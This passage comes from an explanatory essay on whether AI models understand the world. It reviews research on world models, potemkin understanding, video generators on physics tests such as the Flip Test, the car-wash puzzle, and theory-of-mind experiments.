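The network's forces were badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple algorithm the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

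A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so nobody could work out m₂ from the positions alone, which arguably made the task unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by including two correct forces from each test system in the extra training, which left only how the force changes with distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The resulting formula had the force falling with distance, but in the wrong way.

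A smaller experiment gave similar data to three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognize that the law applied. The test was hard and covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well out of date.

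Vafa and colleagues also took a network trained on Othello and taught it to write out the whole board. The boards it wrote often contained errors, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. The network had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to choose a legal move. This qualifies the Othello-GPT result, since a network's representation of the board can be good for one purpose and unreliable for another.

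Even so, that partial knowledge was useful for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the kind used in language models to identify which color had more discs on an Othello board. It was right 95.6% of the time if it had first been trained to predict Othello moves, and 75.4% of the time without that earlier training.

### Potemkin understanding

The taxi and orbit networks were small and specialized. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar problem in general-purpose language models. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

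Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They say exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a few good questions can expose the mistake. They call a set of such questions a keystone, meaning that any person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. A model that answers them correctly and still misapplies the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages.

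"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of requests to produce an example, 40% of requests to edit one, and about 28% of questions about whether something was an example. The paper reports the last figure as a "potemkin rate" of 55% because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 100%.

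The models did poorly, but the claim about people is much weaker than the claim about models because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the test to any people. Students often memorize definitions they can't use, and many adults who can explain the sunk cost fallacy will still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Most people would probably do better than these models at finding a rhyme, but we don't know how much better they would do at game theory.

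The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The closest test is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), in which models judged whether definitions of software terms were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best but still failed on at least a quarter of the terms. They were better at rejecting wrong definitions than at accepting right ones. GPT-5.2 often reasoned correctly but then required a definition to contain more than it needed to, which looks more like excessive strictness than a failure to understand.

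*KLEAR* (2026), a set of questions in Korean, separates knowing a fact from applying it. The questions in each group require the same knowledge but increasingly difficult applications of it. None of the eight models did better at the hardest level than at the middle one. For three Korean models, the share of errors caused by failed application rose from 37% at the easiest level to 77% at the hardest, though these percentages don't show how common errors were. At least some models therefore still had a gap between knowing and applying in November 2026.

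### Knowing something without using it

A failed test doesn't always mean the knowledge is missing. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says. A tired person who botches the grammar of a sentence still knows the grammar. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the distinction to language models and argues that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability. The task may have made extra demands, for example, or one process inside the model may have interfered with another.

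A model may know something it fails to produce, but this defense needs separate evidence that the knowledge is there, or it could excuse every failure. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) provides some. When small and medium-sized models couldn't produce a name, they could usually pick it out from four options. After a correction for lucky guesses, the names they recognized outnumbered those they didn't by 7.6 to 1 in English and 2.6 to 1 in Chinese. Training can also make such knowledge easier to use. A version of one model with extra training in reasoning failed 11.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% for another version of the same model.

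More recent models can also fail to apply knowledge they have. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test with 30 pairs of problems, each with a solvable version and a nearly identical one that a flaw makes impossible. Models sometimes noticed the flaw and reported a solution anyway. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were equally good at recognizing the flaws, but Opus 5.5 gave the better answer in seven pairs and the worse one in none, a difference just short of statistical significance. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap in questions about mental states, which narrowed when models got help.

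Scores can also mislead, because a model can outscore another that understands the task better. In a writing task from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), models had to produce sentences in a mirror pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 understood the pattern, drafted sentences, counted the words and revised them, but it was one word off in two of the three pairs and scored 0.33. Llama 405B, an older model, copied its first three sentences in reverse order and got full marks.

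Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use can be as useless as missing knowledge to someone who depends on the result. An engineer who receives a design for an impossible bridge is no better off if the model detected the problem but didn't report it. The distinction does matter for forecasts, because better instructions, a second check or more training may bring out knowledge the model already has, which should be easier than teaching it something new.

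### When a patchwork of rules is enough

Some researchers think models rely on many narrow rules instead of one coherent model of the world. Vafa and colleagues note that earlier studies had described Othello networks and arithmetic in language models as "bags of heuristics". The orbit network seems to have worked this way, using something like a different law of gravity for each sample.

People also get by on patchy knowledge. A commuter can get home every evening and still draw a map of the city with streets in the wrong order. Kepler's rules are enough to predict where Mars will be next month. Newton's law also makes it possible to answer new questions, such as how much fuel a rocket needs to reach Mars.

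The limits a patchwork puts on a technology therefore depend on how often people ask it something its rules don't cover. The random-walk network was trained on so many odd routes that forced detours were not new to it. Large language models are trained on text about an enormous range of situations, so their rules may cover most of what an office worker or student asks. They are more likely to fail when a situation is both new and important, such as an accident that nobody has described before. A patchwork also makes failures harder to predict, because success on one question is weaker evidence of success on the next.

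### Whether a system trained on text can understand anything

Some critics think such tests are irrelevant because no system trained on text could understand the world. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. Chinese questions come in, and he follows the rules to send out good Chinese answers. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he is only manipulating symbols. Linguists make a related argument about grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. They argue that a model trained on descriptions of coffee lacks this connection because it has never tasted coffee.

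*Language Models Model Language* (2025) replies that language is the totality of texts, so critics who demand grounding are imposing a requirement from their own theories. This defends the models' grasp of language, but it concedes much to those who doubt that the models understand causes, because it also holds that models *only* model language. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, make a better reply to the related complaint that the models merely predict the next word. They argue that a simple training goal doesn't mean the resulting system is simple. Othello-GPT supports their argument, since it learned to keep track of the board although it was trained only to predict moves.

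"Trained on text" is also an increasingly poor description. Keller and Eisenmann point out that many of the most powerful models also process images, sound or video. Agents get direct evidence about interventions because they act and observe the results. The harness around the model can keep track of the situation, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, so agents don't have to keep all of it in their activations. A probe of the model alone would therefore miss a street map stored in a file.

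None of this answers Searle, who would say that a man with a camera and a filing cabinet still doesn't understand Chinese, but the argument about social change doesn't depend on answering him. Suppose he is right, and a system without any understanding still gives correct advice in familiar, altered and completely new cases. It would affect hospitals and offices just as it would if it understood, so its lack of understanding in Searle's sense couldn't hold back social change. If Searle is wrong but the system fails whenever a case changes slightly, it would be unsafe to use even if we called it intelligent.

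## Understanding physical causes

A box near the edge of a table is a good test of physical understanding because a few centimeters can determine whether it falls. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that infants only a few months old look longer when a precariously perched box doesn't fall, which psychologists interpret as surprise. Infants also expect that a ball won't pass through a wall, or vanish in one place and reappear in another.

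These expectations are part of the intuitive physics that Lake and colleagues found missing from neural networks. The infant experiments compare pairs of events that differ in only one respect, and the same method can be used to test machines. For example, the IntPhys dataset pairs possible videos with impossible ones in which an object disappears, changes shape or reverses its path (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*).

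Cognitive scientists still disagree about how people make judgments about physical causes. Some think the mind runs a rough simulation, like the physics engine of a video game, while others think it uses a patchwork of separate rules, as some AI models seem to.

### Three kinds of system

People often mix up three kinds of system when they make claims about AI and physics. A video generator produces a clip from a text prompt and often a starting picture. Some developers promote video generators as world models that could let robots rehearse their actions. A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words. A measuring agent is a vision-language model that can also write and run programs. For example, it can find the edge of a table in a picture, measure how far a box sticks out past it, and calculate what will happen.

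A video generator has the hardest task because it must produce every frame of what happens next, while the other two only have to predict the outcome. Its errors can also be easy to miss, since a clip of a box falling off a table may look perfect even though the box in the starting picture would not have fallen.

### The Flip Test

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, designed the Flip Test to catch this mistake. Its basic level has 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures from 25 tasks. In one pair, a cube 20 centimeters wide sits at the edge of a desk. Its center of mass is 2.9 centimeters inside the edge in one picture, so it should stay, and 2.9 centimeters past the edge in the other, so it should fall. Other tasks involve judging whether a ball fits through a pipe, which way a seesaw tips, or whether a whole row of dominoes falls. Half of the pairs come from a physics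 simulator and half show realistic everyday scenes.

Each of 11 video generators made one video from each picture, using a prompt that named the possible outcomes. Two Gemini models, which were not given the right answer, then labeled the outcome shown in each video. A picture counted as correct only if both labels matched the right answer, and a pair counted as solved only if both of its pictures were correct.

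Flipping a coin for each picture would solve 25% of the pairs, because the chance of being right twice is 0.5 × 0.5. A model that ignores the difference between the pictures, for example by always making the cube fall, gets one picture right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on pictures and 0% on pairs.

The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of the pairs, and the worst solved 5.7%. None of the 11 generators solved any of the pairs with the simulated box on the desk. The table shows the best generator's results on its 300 pairs.

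| Result for the pair | Everyday scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes right | 47 | 8 |
| Same outcome in both videos | 86 | 100 |
| Two different outcomes, both wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Unclear video, or the judges disagreed | 13 | 38 |

For each task, the generators usually produce one particular outcome for both pictures, which is how they can score below the 25% expected from random guessing. When random guesses differ between the two pictures, they are the wrong way round about as often as they are right. In everyday scenes, the 11 generators together got 307 pairs right and 55 the wrong way round (calculated from the published counts), so when they did respond to the difference, they usually responded correctly. In simulated scenes the count was 60 to 42, which is not much better than chance.

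Luo and colleagues think the everyday scenes offer shortcuts, such as a cup that visibly hangs over a table edge. Some of these tasks also depend less on exact measurement, such as one where the pictures differ in whether a brush has paint on it. Each simulated pair differs in only one quantity, such as the width of a ball.

A model could also pass the basic level by changing its prediction after any change in the picture. To check for this, the next level shows the same object in four positions, separated by three equal steps, and only the middle step crosses the tipping point. A model that follows the physics should change its prediction at the middle step and keep it at the other two. The 11 video generators changed their predictions about as often at the other two steps as at the middle one. For each generator, the difference was between −7 and +7 percentage points and not clearly different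 from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that saw the same pictures but answered in words, changed its answer at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others.

The strictest level places an object at 30 positions in each scene, most of them close to the tipping point, to find out where a model locates that point. Luo and colleagues ran it on three of the video generators. The generated videos showed the event, such as a box falling, at most 6 percentage points more often when the object was past the tipping point than when it was short of it. For the vision-language model Gemini 4 Argon, the difference was 62 points, although the model tended to predict the event slightly short of the tipping point.

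Luo and colleagues then gave the generators the correct outcome in the prompt, for instance that the box tips over and falls to the floor, instead of naming both possible outcomes. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. This suggests that it can usually draw either outcome but can't determine from the picture which one should happen. Its drawing is also imperfect, since it still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs with the outcome given. Only one judge scored this experiment, which makes the comparison slightly generous. With that judge alone, the generator's original score on everyday pairs would have been 34.7% instead of 31.3%.

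### What measuring adds

The pictures contained the information that the video generators missed. Luo and colleagues gave the same picture and description to three systems built on Gemini 4 Argon. The first answered directly from the picture. The second wrote programs to measure the picture before answering. The third measured the picture and then rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator.

Looking alone gave the right answer for 87.3% of the everyday pairs but was unreliable near the tipping point. In the test with 30 positions, its accuracy was 74.2% overall and only 38% at the positions closest to that point. The mistakes within each task tended to go in one direction, with 42 blocks resting on a slope judged to be sliding and 25 collapsing towers judged stable. The measuring agent did better, solving 93.3% of the everyday pairs and getting only three of the 480 pictures in the 30-position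 test wrong.

The simulator changed only 4 of 761 answers. Once the agent knows where the box's center of mass is, the physics is simple, because the box falls if that point is past the edge. The agent struggled to see precisely enough to judge close cases.

The failure is therefore specific to video generators, and a badly generated video doesn't show that AI in general fails to understand the physical world. Google makes both the generator that solved 18.3% of the pairs and the model behind the agent that came close to the true boundary.

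The agent's success has limits too. In most of these tasks one quantity decides the outcome, and the agent had no time limit for working on a still picture. A typical run took about ten minutes, far too slow to catch a cup as it slides off a tray. The agent was weakest where depth mattered and it had only one view, solving just 60% of the pairs in which a stack of books leaned on a prop.

Vision-language models have only recently become good at such questions. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about balance, levers and inertia. On the questions about an object's center of mass, GPT-4o (2024) scored 37.5% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 70%. A test of GPT-4o would have supported the sceptics much more strongly than a test of Gemini 4 does.

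### How far the Flip Test can be trusted

Two AI judges scored every video, and they make mistakes. When people labeled 600 of the videos, one of the judges agreed with them on 79%. The two judges gave the same label to 86% of all videos, and each disagreement counted against the generator, which lowers scores. Errors of this size matter when two generators are a few points apart, but they can't explain the gap between a generator that solves 31% of the everyday pairs and an agent that solves 93%.

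Luo and colleagues made only one video per picture, although a generator can produce different videos from the same prompt. Suppose a generator makes the box fall in 10% of its videos when the box is safe and in 30% when it isn't. That generator responds to the edge to some degree, but one video per picture would rarely show it. The stricter levels partly make up for this by averaging over many pictures, which would probably have detected an effect this large.

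The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The 11 generators didn't include Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine, Seedance 2.0 or Kling 3.0, which are among the best known. The evidence that other kinds of system do better comes entirely from Gemini models, so it shows only that such a system can succeed.

Only 59 of the 300 pictures of everyday scenes come from filmed events. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic images, for which the researchers set the correct outcome themselves. Without human scores, nobody knows how many of the closest cases a person would get right by eye. In the closest of the simulated pipe pairs, for example, the ball is only 5 millimeters wider or narrower than its pipe.

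### Changed causes and unusual tools

Another test did include the four missing generators, and they also failed often. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 319 pairs of prompts, and both prompts in a pair share the same starting picture. The pictures come from real driving and from robot arms at work. In one pair, a car either creeps forward gently or launches at full power. The prompts leave out the result, so the generator has to work out that the car will end up much farther down the road with the second prompt.

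Grok Imagine scored highest of nine generators, at 51.7%, just ahead of Veo 3.1. That score averages four checks, one of which measures only whether the two videos have matching backgrounds. Grok Imagine passed the most important check here, whether the two outcomes differed in the right way, 45.1% of the time.

The generators did better when the cause was easy to see. Averaged across models, they got the outcome right in 40.4% of the pairs about how hard or how far something moves, 14.2% of those about slippery surfaces, and 7.4% of those about differences in an object's mass. A light object and a heavy one can look the same in the first picture, so the generator has to work out the effect from the word "heavy".

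Cai and colleagues emphasize that two videos can each look fine and still fail as a pair, but this seems fairly rare in their data. Of the 314 pairs in which both videos passed every individual check, only 8.3% had the wrong difference in outcome. Most failures also show up in the individual videos, for example when a car doesn't do what the prompt asked.

Video generators also struggle to show people using objects in unusual ways. In *TAILOR*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) took 80 ordinary jobs done with tools and added four odd tools to each, two that would work, such as a coin in place of a screwdriver, and two that couldn't, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot. They asked image and video generators to show what would happen, and human raters checked whether the tool acted as it should and whether the result was right.

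| Model | Usual tool | Odd tool that works | Tool that can't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana-2 (images) | 78% | 55% | 51% |
| Sora 2 (video) | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| HunyuanVideo (video) | 47% | 34% | 20% |

A model that had only learned which tools go with which jobs would produce this pattern. Its training data includes thousands of examples of knives cutting carrots, so it may show the carrot falling into slices whatever the tool is.

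Describing the outcome in the prompt hardly helped the video generators in *TAILOR*. With odd tools, Sora 2 scored 46% when the prompt described the outcome and 49% when it didn't. The same kind of help raised scores much more in the Flip Test, probably because both outcomes there are ordinary. Training videos show plenty of boxes falling and plenty staying put, so the prompt only has to specify which to generate, but those videos seldom show a sponge failing to cut a carrot.

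### Physics inside video encoders

Some video models carry more physical information than these scores suggest. Joseph and colleagues studied the encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which turn a video into activations without generating a new video. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting a compressed description of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in missing pixels. The researchers trained probes to classify videos as physically possible or impossible from these activations.

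Probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance, but about a third of the way through the network their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. The probed information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. The largest version of VideoMAE-v2, which is trained on pixels, showed a similar jump in accuracy, though the smaller versions didn't show it reliably. Training on pixels therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning this information.

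To check whether the network used this information, Joseph and colleagues also disrupted certain parts of the layers around the jump. The network then did much worse on physics, while its recognition of still images barely changed. But they found nothing like a physics engine. The network represented the direction in which an object moved and whether an event was possible in almost entirely separate parts of its activations, whereas a physics engine would use the direction to judge the event.

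These results come from encoders, so they don't show that a video generator contains the same information. Noticing that an object has vanished is also much easier than noticing that a box sits three centimeters too far over an edge.

An encoder can still help a generator. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had generators make 16 videos for each prompt and used V-JEPA 2 to pick the one whose continuation best matched its own predictions. They scored the results on Physics-IQ, which compares generated videos with recordings of what really happened. Sora 2's score rose from 42.3 to 46.4 out of 100, and MAGI-1's rose from 29.8 to 36.6 when it started from a single picture. The generators could already make the better videos, so some of their bad physics comes from how people sample from them. The gains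 were modest, though, and most of the errors remained.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A robot that could tidy a stranger's kitchen would be stronger evidence of physical understanding than any video. It would have to handle unfamiliar cupboards and pans of unknown weight, and its mistakes would break things. It might also have to improvise with whatever tools it found, something the generators in *TAILOR* did badly.

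The video tests matter for robotics because developers want robots to try out an action in a world model before performing it. Luo and colleagues point out that trial and error in the real world is slow and costly. But a model that predicts the same result however far a glass is pushed onto a shelf can't help a robot decide how far to push it. Two video models built for robotics, VPP2 and LingBot-Video, solved 8.0% and 6.3% of the pairs in the Flip Test, fewer than most of the general-purpose generators.

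None of these benchmarks tested a robot doing chores, so they don't measure how often one would succeed in an unfamiliar home. Unlike a video generator, a robot can move slowly, look again after each movement and feel a glass start to slip, so it may manage with rather poor predictions. But it also has to grip and lift things, and accurate prediction alone isn't enough for that. This evidence leaves open whether robots can handle unfamiliar household tasks, though weak video prediction is one reason to doubt it.

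### Driving to the car wash

Language models can also overlook physical requirements in questions without pictures. One such question asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. The question spread on social media in February 2026, after four chatbots all recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times through Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive.

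Some of the right answers came from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar model once recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, the model made the same argument but recommended walking each time.

Newer models do much better on the original question. Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash* records one answer each from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5, and all four recommended driving. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gave the same answer in another Opper session. But the puzzle is now famous, and Claude Fable 5 called it "a classic trick question". A model may have learned the answer without getting any better at noticing unstated requirements.

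*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 minimal pairs. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, they don't need the car, and walking is the better choice. A model that always answers "drive" gets the original puzzle right and the gift-card version wrong. The score is therefore the percentage of cases in which a model chooses the more demanding action when something requires it, minus the percentage in which it chooses that action when nothing does. A perfect model scores 100 points, and one that ignores the requirement scores 0.

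| | Demanding action when required | Demanding action when not required | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it also applied requirements that weren't there. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

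All ten models in this test date from July 2026 or earlier, and most did well overall. They did worst on puzzles like the car-wash question, in which an object has to be at the destination. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, only 46% of the models' answers on average were to drive, even though the car-wash question had been famous for months.

An experiment with seven open models suggests why. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how strongly each model preferred walking. If a model had understood that the car must come along, distance wouldn't matter. But the preference for walking weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the preference towards driving at every distance. Six of the models recommended walking at short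 range and switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

These models have learned that a car wash needs a car, and the right prompt can bring that knowledge out. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the puzzle wrong in all 20 attempts, but got it right 85% of the time when the prompt made it spell out the situation and the task before answering. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 1,145 requests that hide an impossibility, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters under water. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When asked about the hidden fact separately, models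 that had gone along with a request could often state it. The 54.8% is a poor guide to everyday use, because the study deliberately kept the requests that had fooled a strong model.

It is less clear whether prompts like Jo's make a model reason better. Jo used only the original puzzle, so a prompt that only made the model favor driving would have looked just as good. Li, Zhang and colleagues used their pairs to test three kinds of reasoning prompt on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations brought a reliable improvement, which was small.

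Such fixes can also fail when they are part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's study, tested the same kind of prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When used alone, the prompt led to the right answer in all 100 attempts. Inside the long instructions of a real product, it worked in 6 of 20 attempts in one case and in none of 20 in another.

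## Understanding what people think and why they act

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look for it in the basket, because she doesn't know Anne moved it. Anyone who expects her to look in the box has confused what they know with what Sally knows.

This story is the best-known test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. It works because Sally's belief is false. If she had watched Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly by pointing to the marble, without considering what Sally thinks. According to Keller and Eisenmann, children develop theory of mind between the ages of four and six.

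In another standard story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so when she reads the label, she believes the bag contains chocolate. If the bag is made of clear plastic, Sam can see the popcorn, so the correct answer to what she believes is inside becomes "popcorn". Most of the words in the story stay the same, so a system that has only learned how such stories usually end will still answer "chocolate".

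### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to several models. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, comparable to children of three and a half, and a January 2022 version solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds. Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, later told PsyPost (2025) that predicting words might produce this ability because what people write reflects their reasoning, personality and emotions, so a system that predicts their next word has to model those too.

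In a comment quoted in HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?*, Melanie Mitchell argued that the models were keeping track of variables in simple stories, and that calling this theory of mind was "vast over-interpretation".

Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist who had helped write *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, tested GPT-3.5 on slightly changed versions of two of Kosinski's stories (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). One was the popcorn story, and the other was a version of the marble story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 had answered both originals correctly. The table shows the probability it gave to the wrong answer after each change.

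| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
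| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is on the first one | 97% |
| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

The failures also depended on the wording. When Ullman asked GPT-3.5 what Sam would be delighted to eat, instead of what she believed, it favored the right answer for the transparent bag. He had originally reported a failure there too, but then discovered that an extra space in his prompt had changed the answer.

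Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right and then completely fails at 213 × 261, it probably memorized the simple ones, and a score of 99% would hide this.

Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a stricter test. Each task now had a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. The true-belief stories make it harder to pass by always assuming that the character is mistaken. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight stories right, which random guessing between two answers would achieve once in 256 attempts. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Two GPT-3.5 models solved 20%, and older models solved none.

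*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison missing from the dispute by testing adults on the altered stories. It found, as Ullman had, that GPT models did poorly, but its 757 human participants also failed half of the alterations, so some of the "trivial" changes are evidently not trivial for people either.

It is also unclear whether the models' errors came from misunderstanding minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often failed to make the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. This is as much a gap in physical common sense as in social understanding.

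Strachan and colleagues also compared models with people on five established tests. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints and explaining characters' odd remarks, and as well as people on false beliefs. It did worse only on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Lisa visits a friend who has just put up new curtains and calls them horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 usually replied to such questions that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, it answered correctly every time.

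LLaMA2-70B, an otherwise weaker model, outscored people on the same faux pas test, possibly because it tended to assume ignorance regardless of the story. The scores are a misleading way to rank the two models, because GPT-4 lost points through caution while LLaMA2-70B probably gained them through bias.

### Reasoning models on altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated Ullman's experiment with newer models. They wrote new stories because the models might have seen his in training. For example, toys replaced the popcorn, and the misleading label was on a shoe box. Full marks required a correct answer and a correct explanation. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores. The second column covers Ullman's four changes to the label story and the one with the phone call.

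| Model | Label changes and phone call | Transparent containers, moved object | "On" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with written reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, without written reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |

De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of social reasoning. In one of their examples, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without written reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there. It could evidently work out the answer but hadn't done so the first time.

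This explanation is plausible, but with only two questions per change, the experiment is too small to measure the effect. Switching off Claude's written reasoning also doesn't turn it into a model that was never trained to reason.

The results for the two changes that nearly every model failed are harder to interpret. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the intended answer, the suitcase, is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. But the story doesn't mention Adu looking around, and it adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably think the question is about where he goes first. Without human answers to the same stories,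 the models' scores of zero are weak evidence that they understand people worse than we do.

De Haan and colleagues reprint results from another test, ParaphrasedToMi, that show a clearer weakness in the first reasoning models. The test includes stories in which a character is mistaken and others in which the character is right.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
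| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on questions about false beliefs but much worse on questions about true ones. A model that assumed everyone in such stories was mistaken would produce the same pattern. The full o1 model didn't get worse in this way with more reasoning, but it still got at least half of the true-belief questions wrong. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, but the result is a good reason to distrust any later score that covers only false beliefs.

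The strongest recent models no longer need written reasoning for the standard stories. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a test in which models had to answer immediately, without first writing out their reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT). GPT-6 Astra got 99% of 4,500 Sally-Anne questions right, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5. The comparison is inexact because GPT-6 Astra received a different prompt and answered each question once instead of eight times, but these differences seem small next to the 40-point gap.

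GPT-6 Astra improved just as much over GPT-5.5 on tasks that don't involve people. It scored 100% on questions that require following a chain of references from one item to the next, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The gain on Sally-Anne stories may therefore come from a general improvement in keeping track of several facts at once.

### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Experiments on the internal workings of smaller models also suggest that models rely heavily on general abilities to work out what people think. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another, in two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B.

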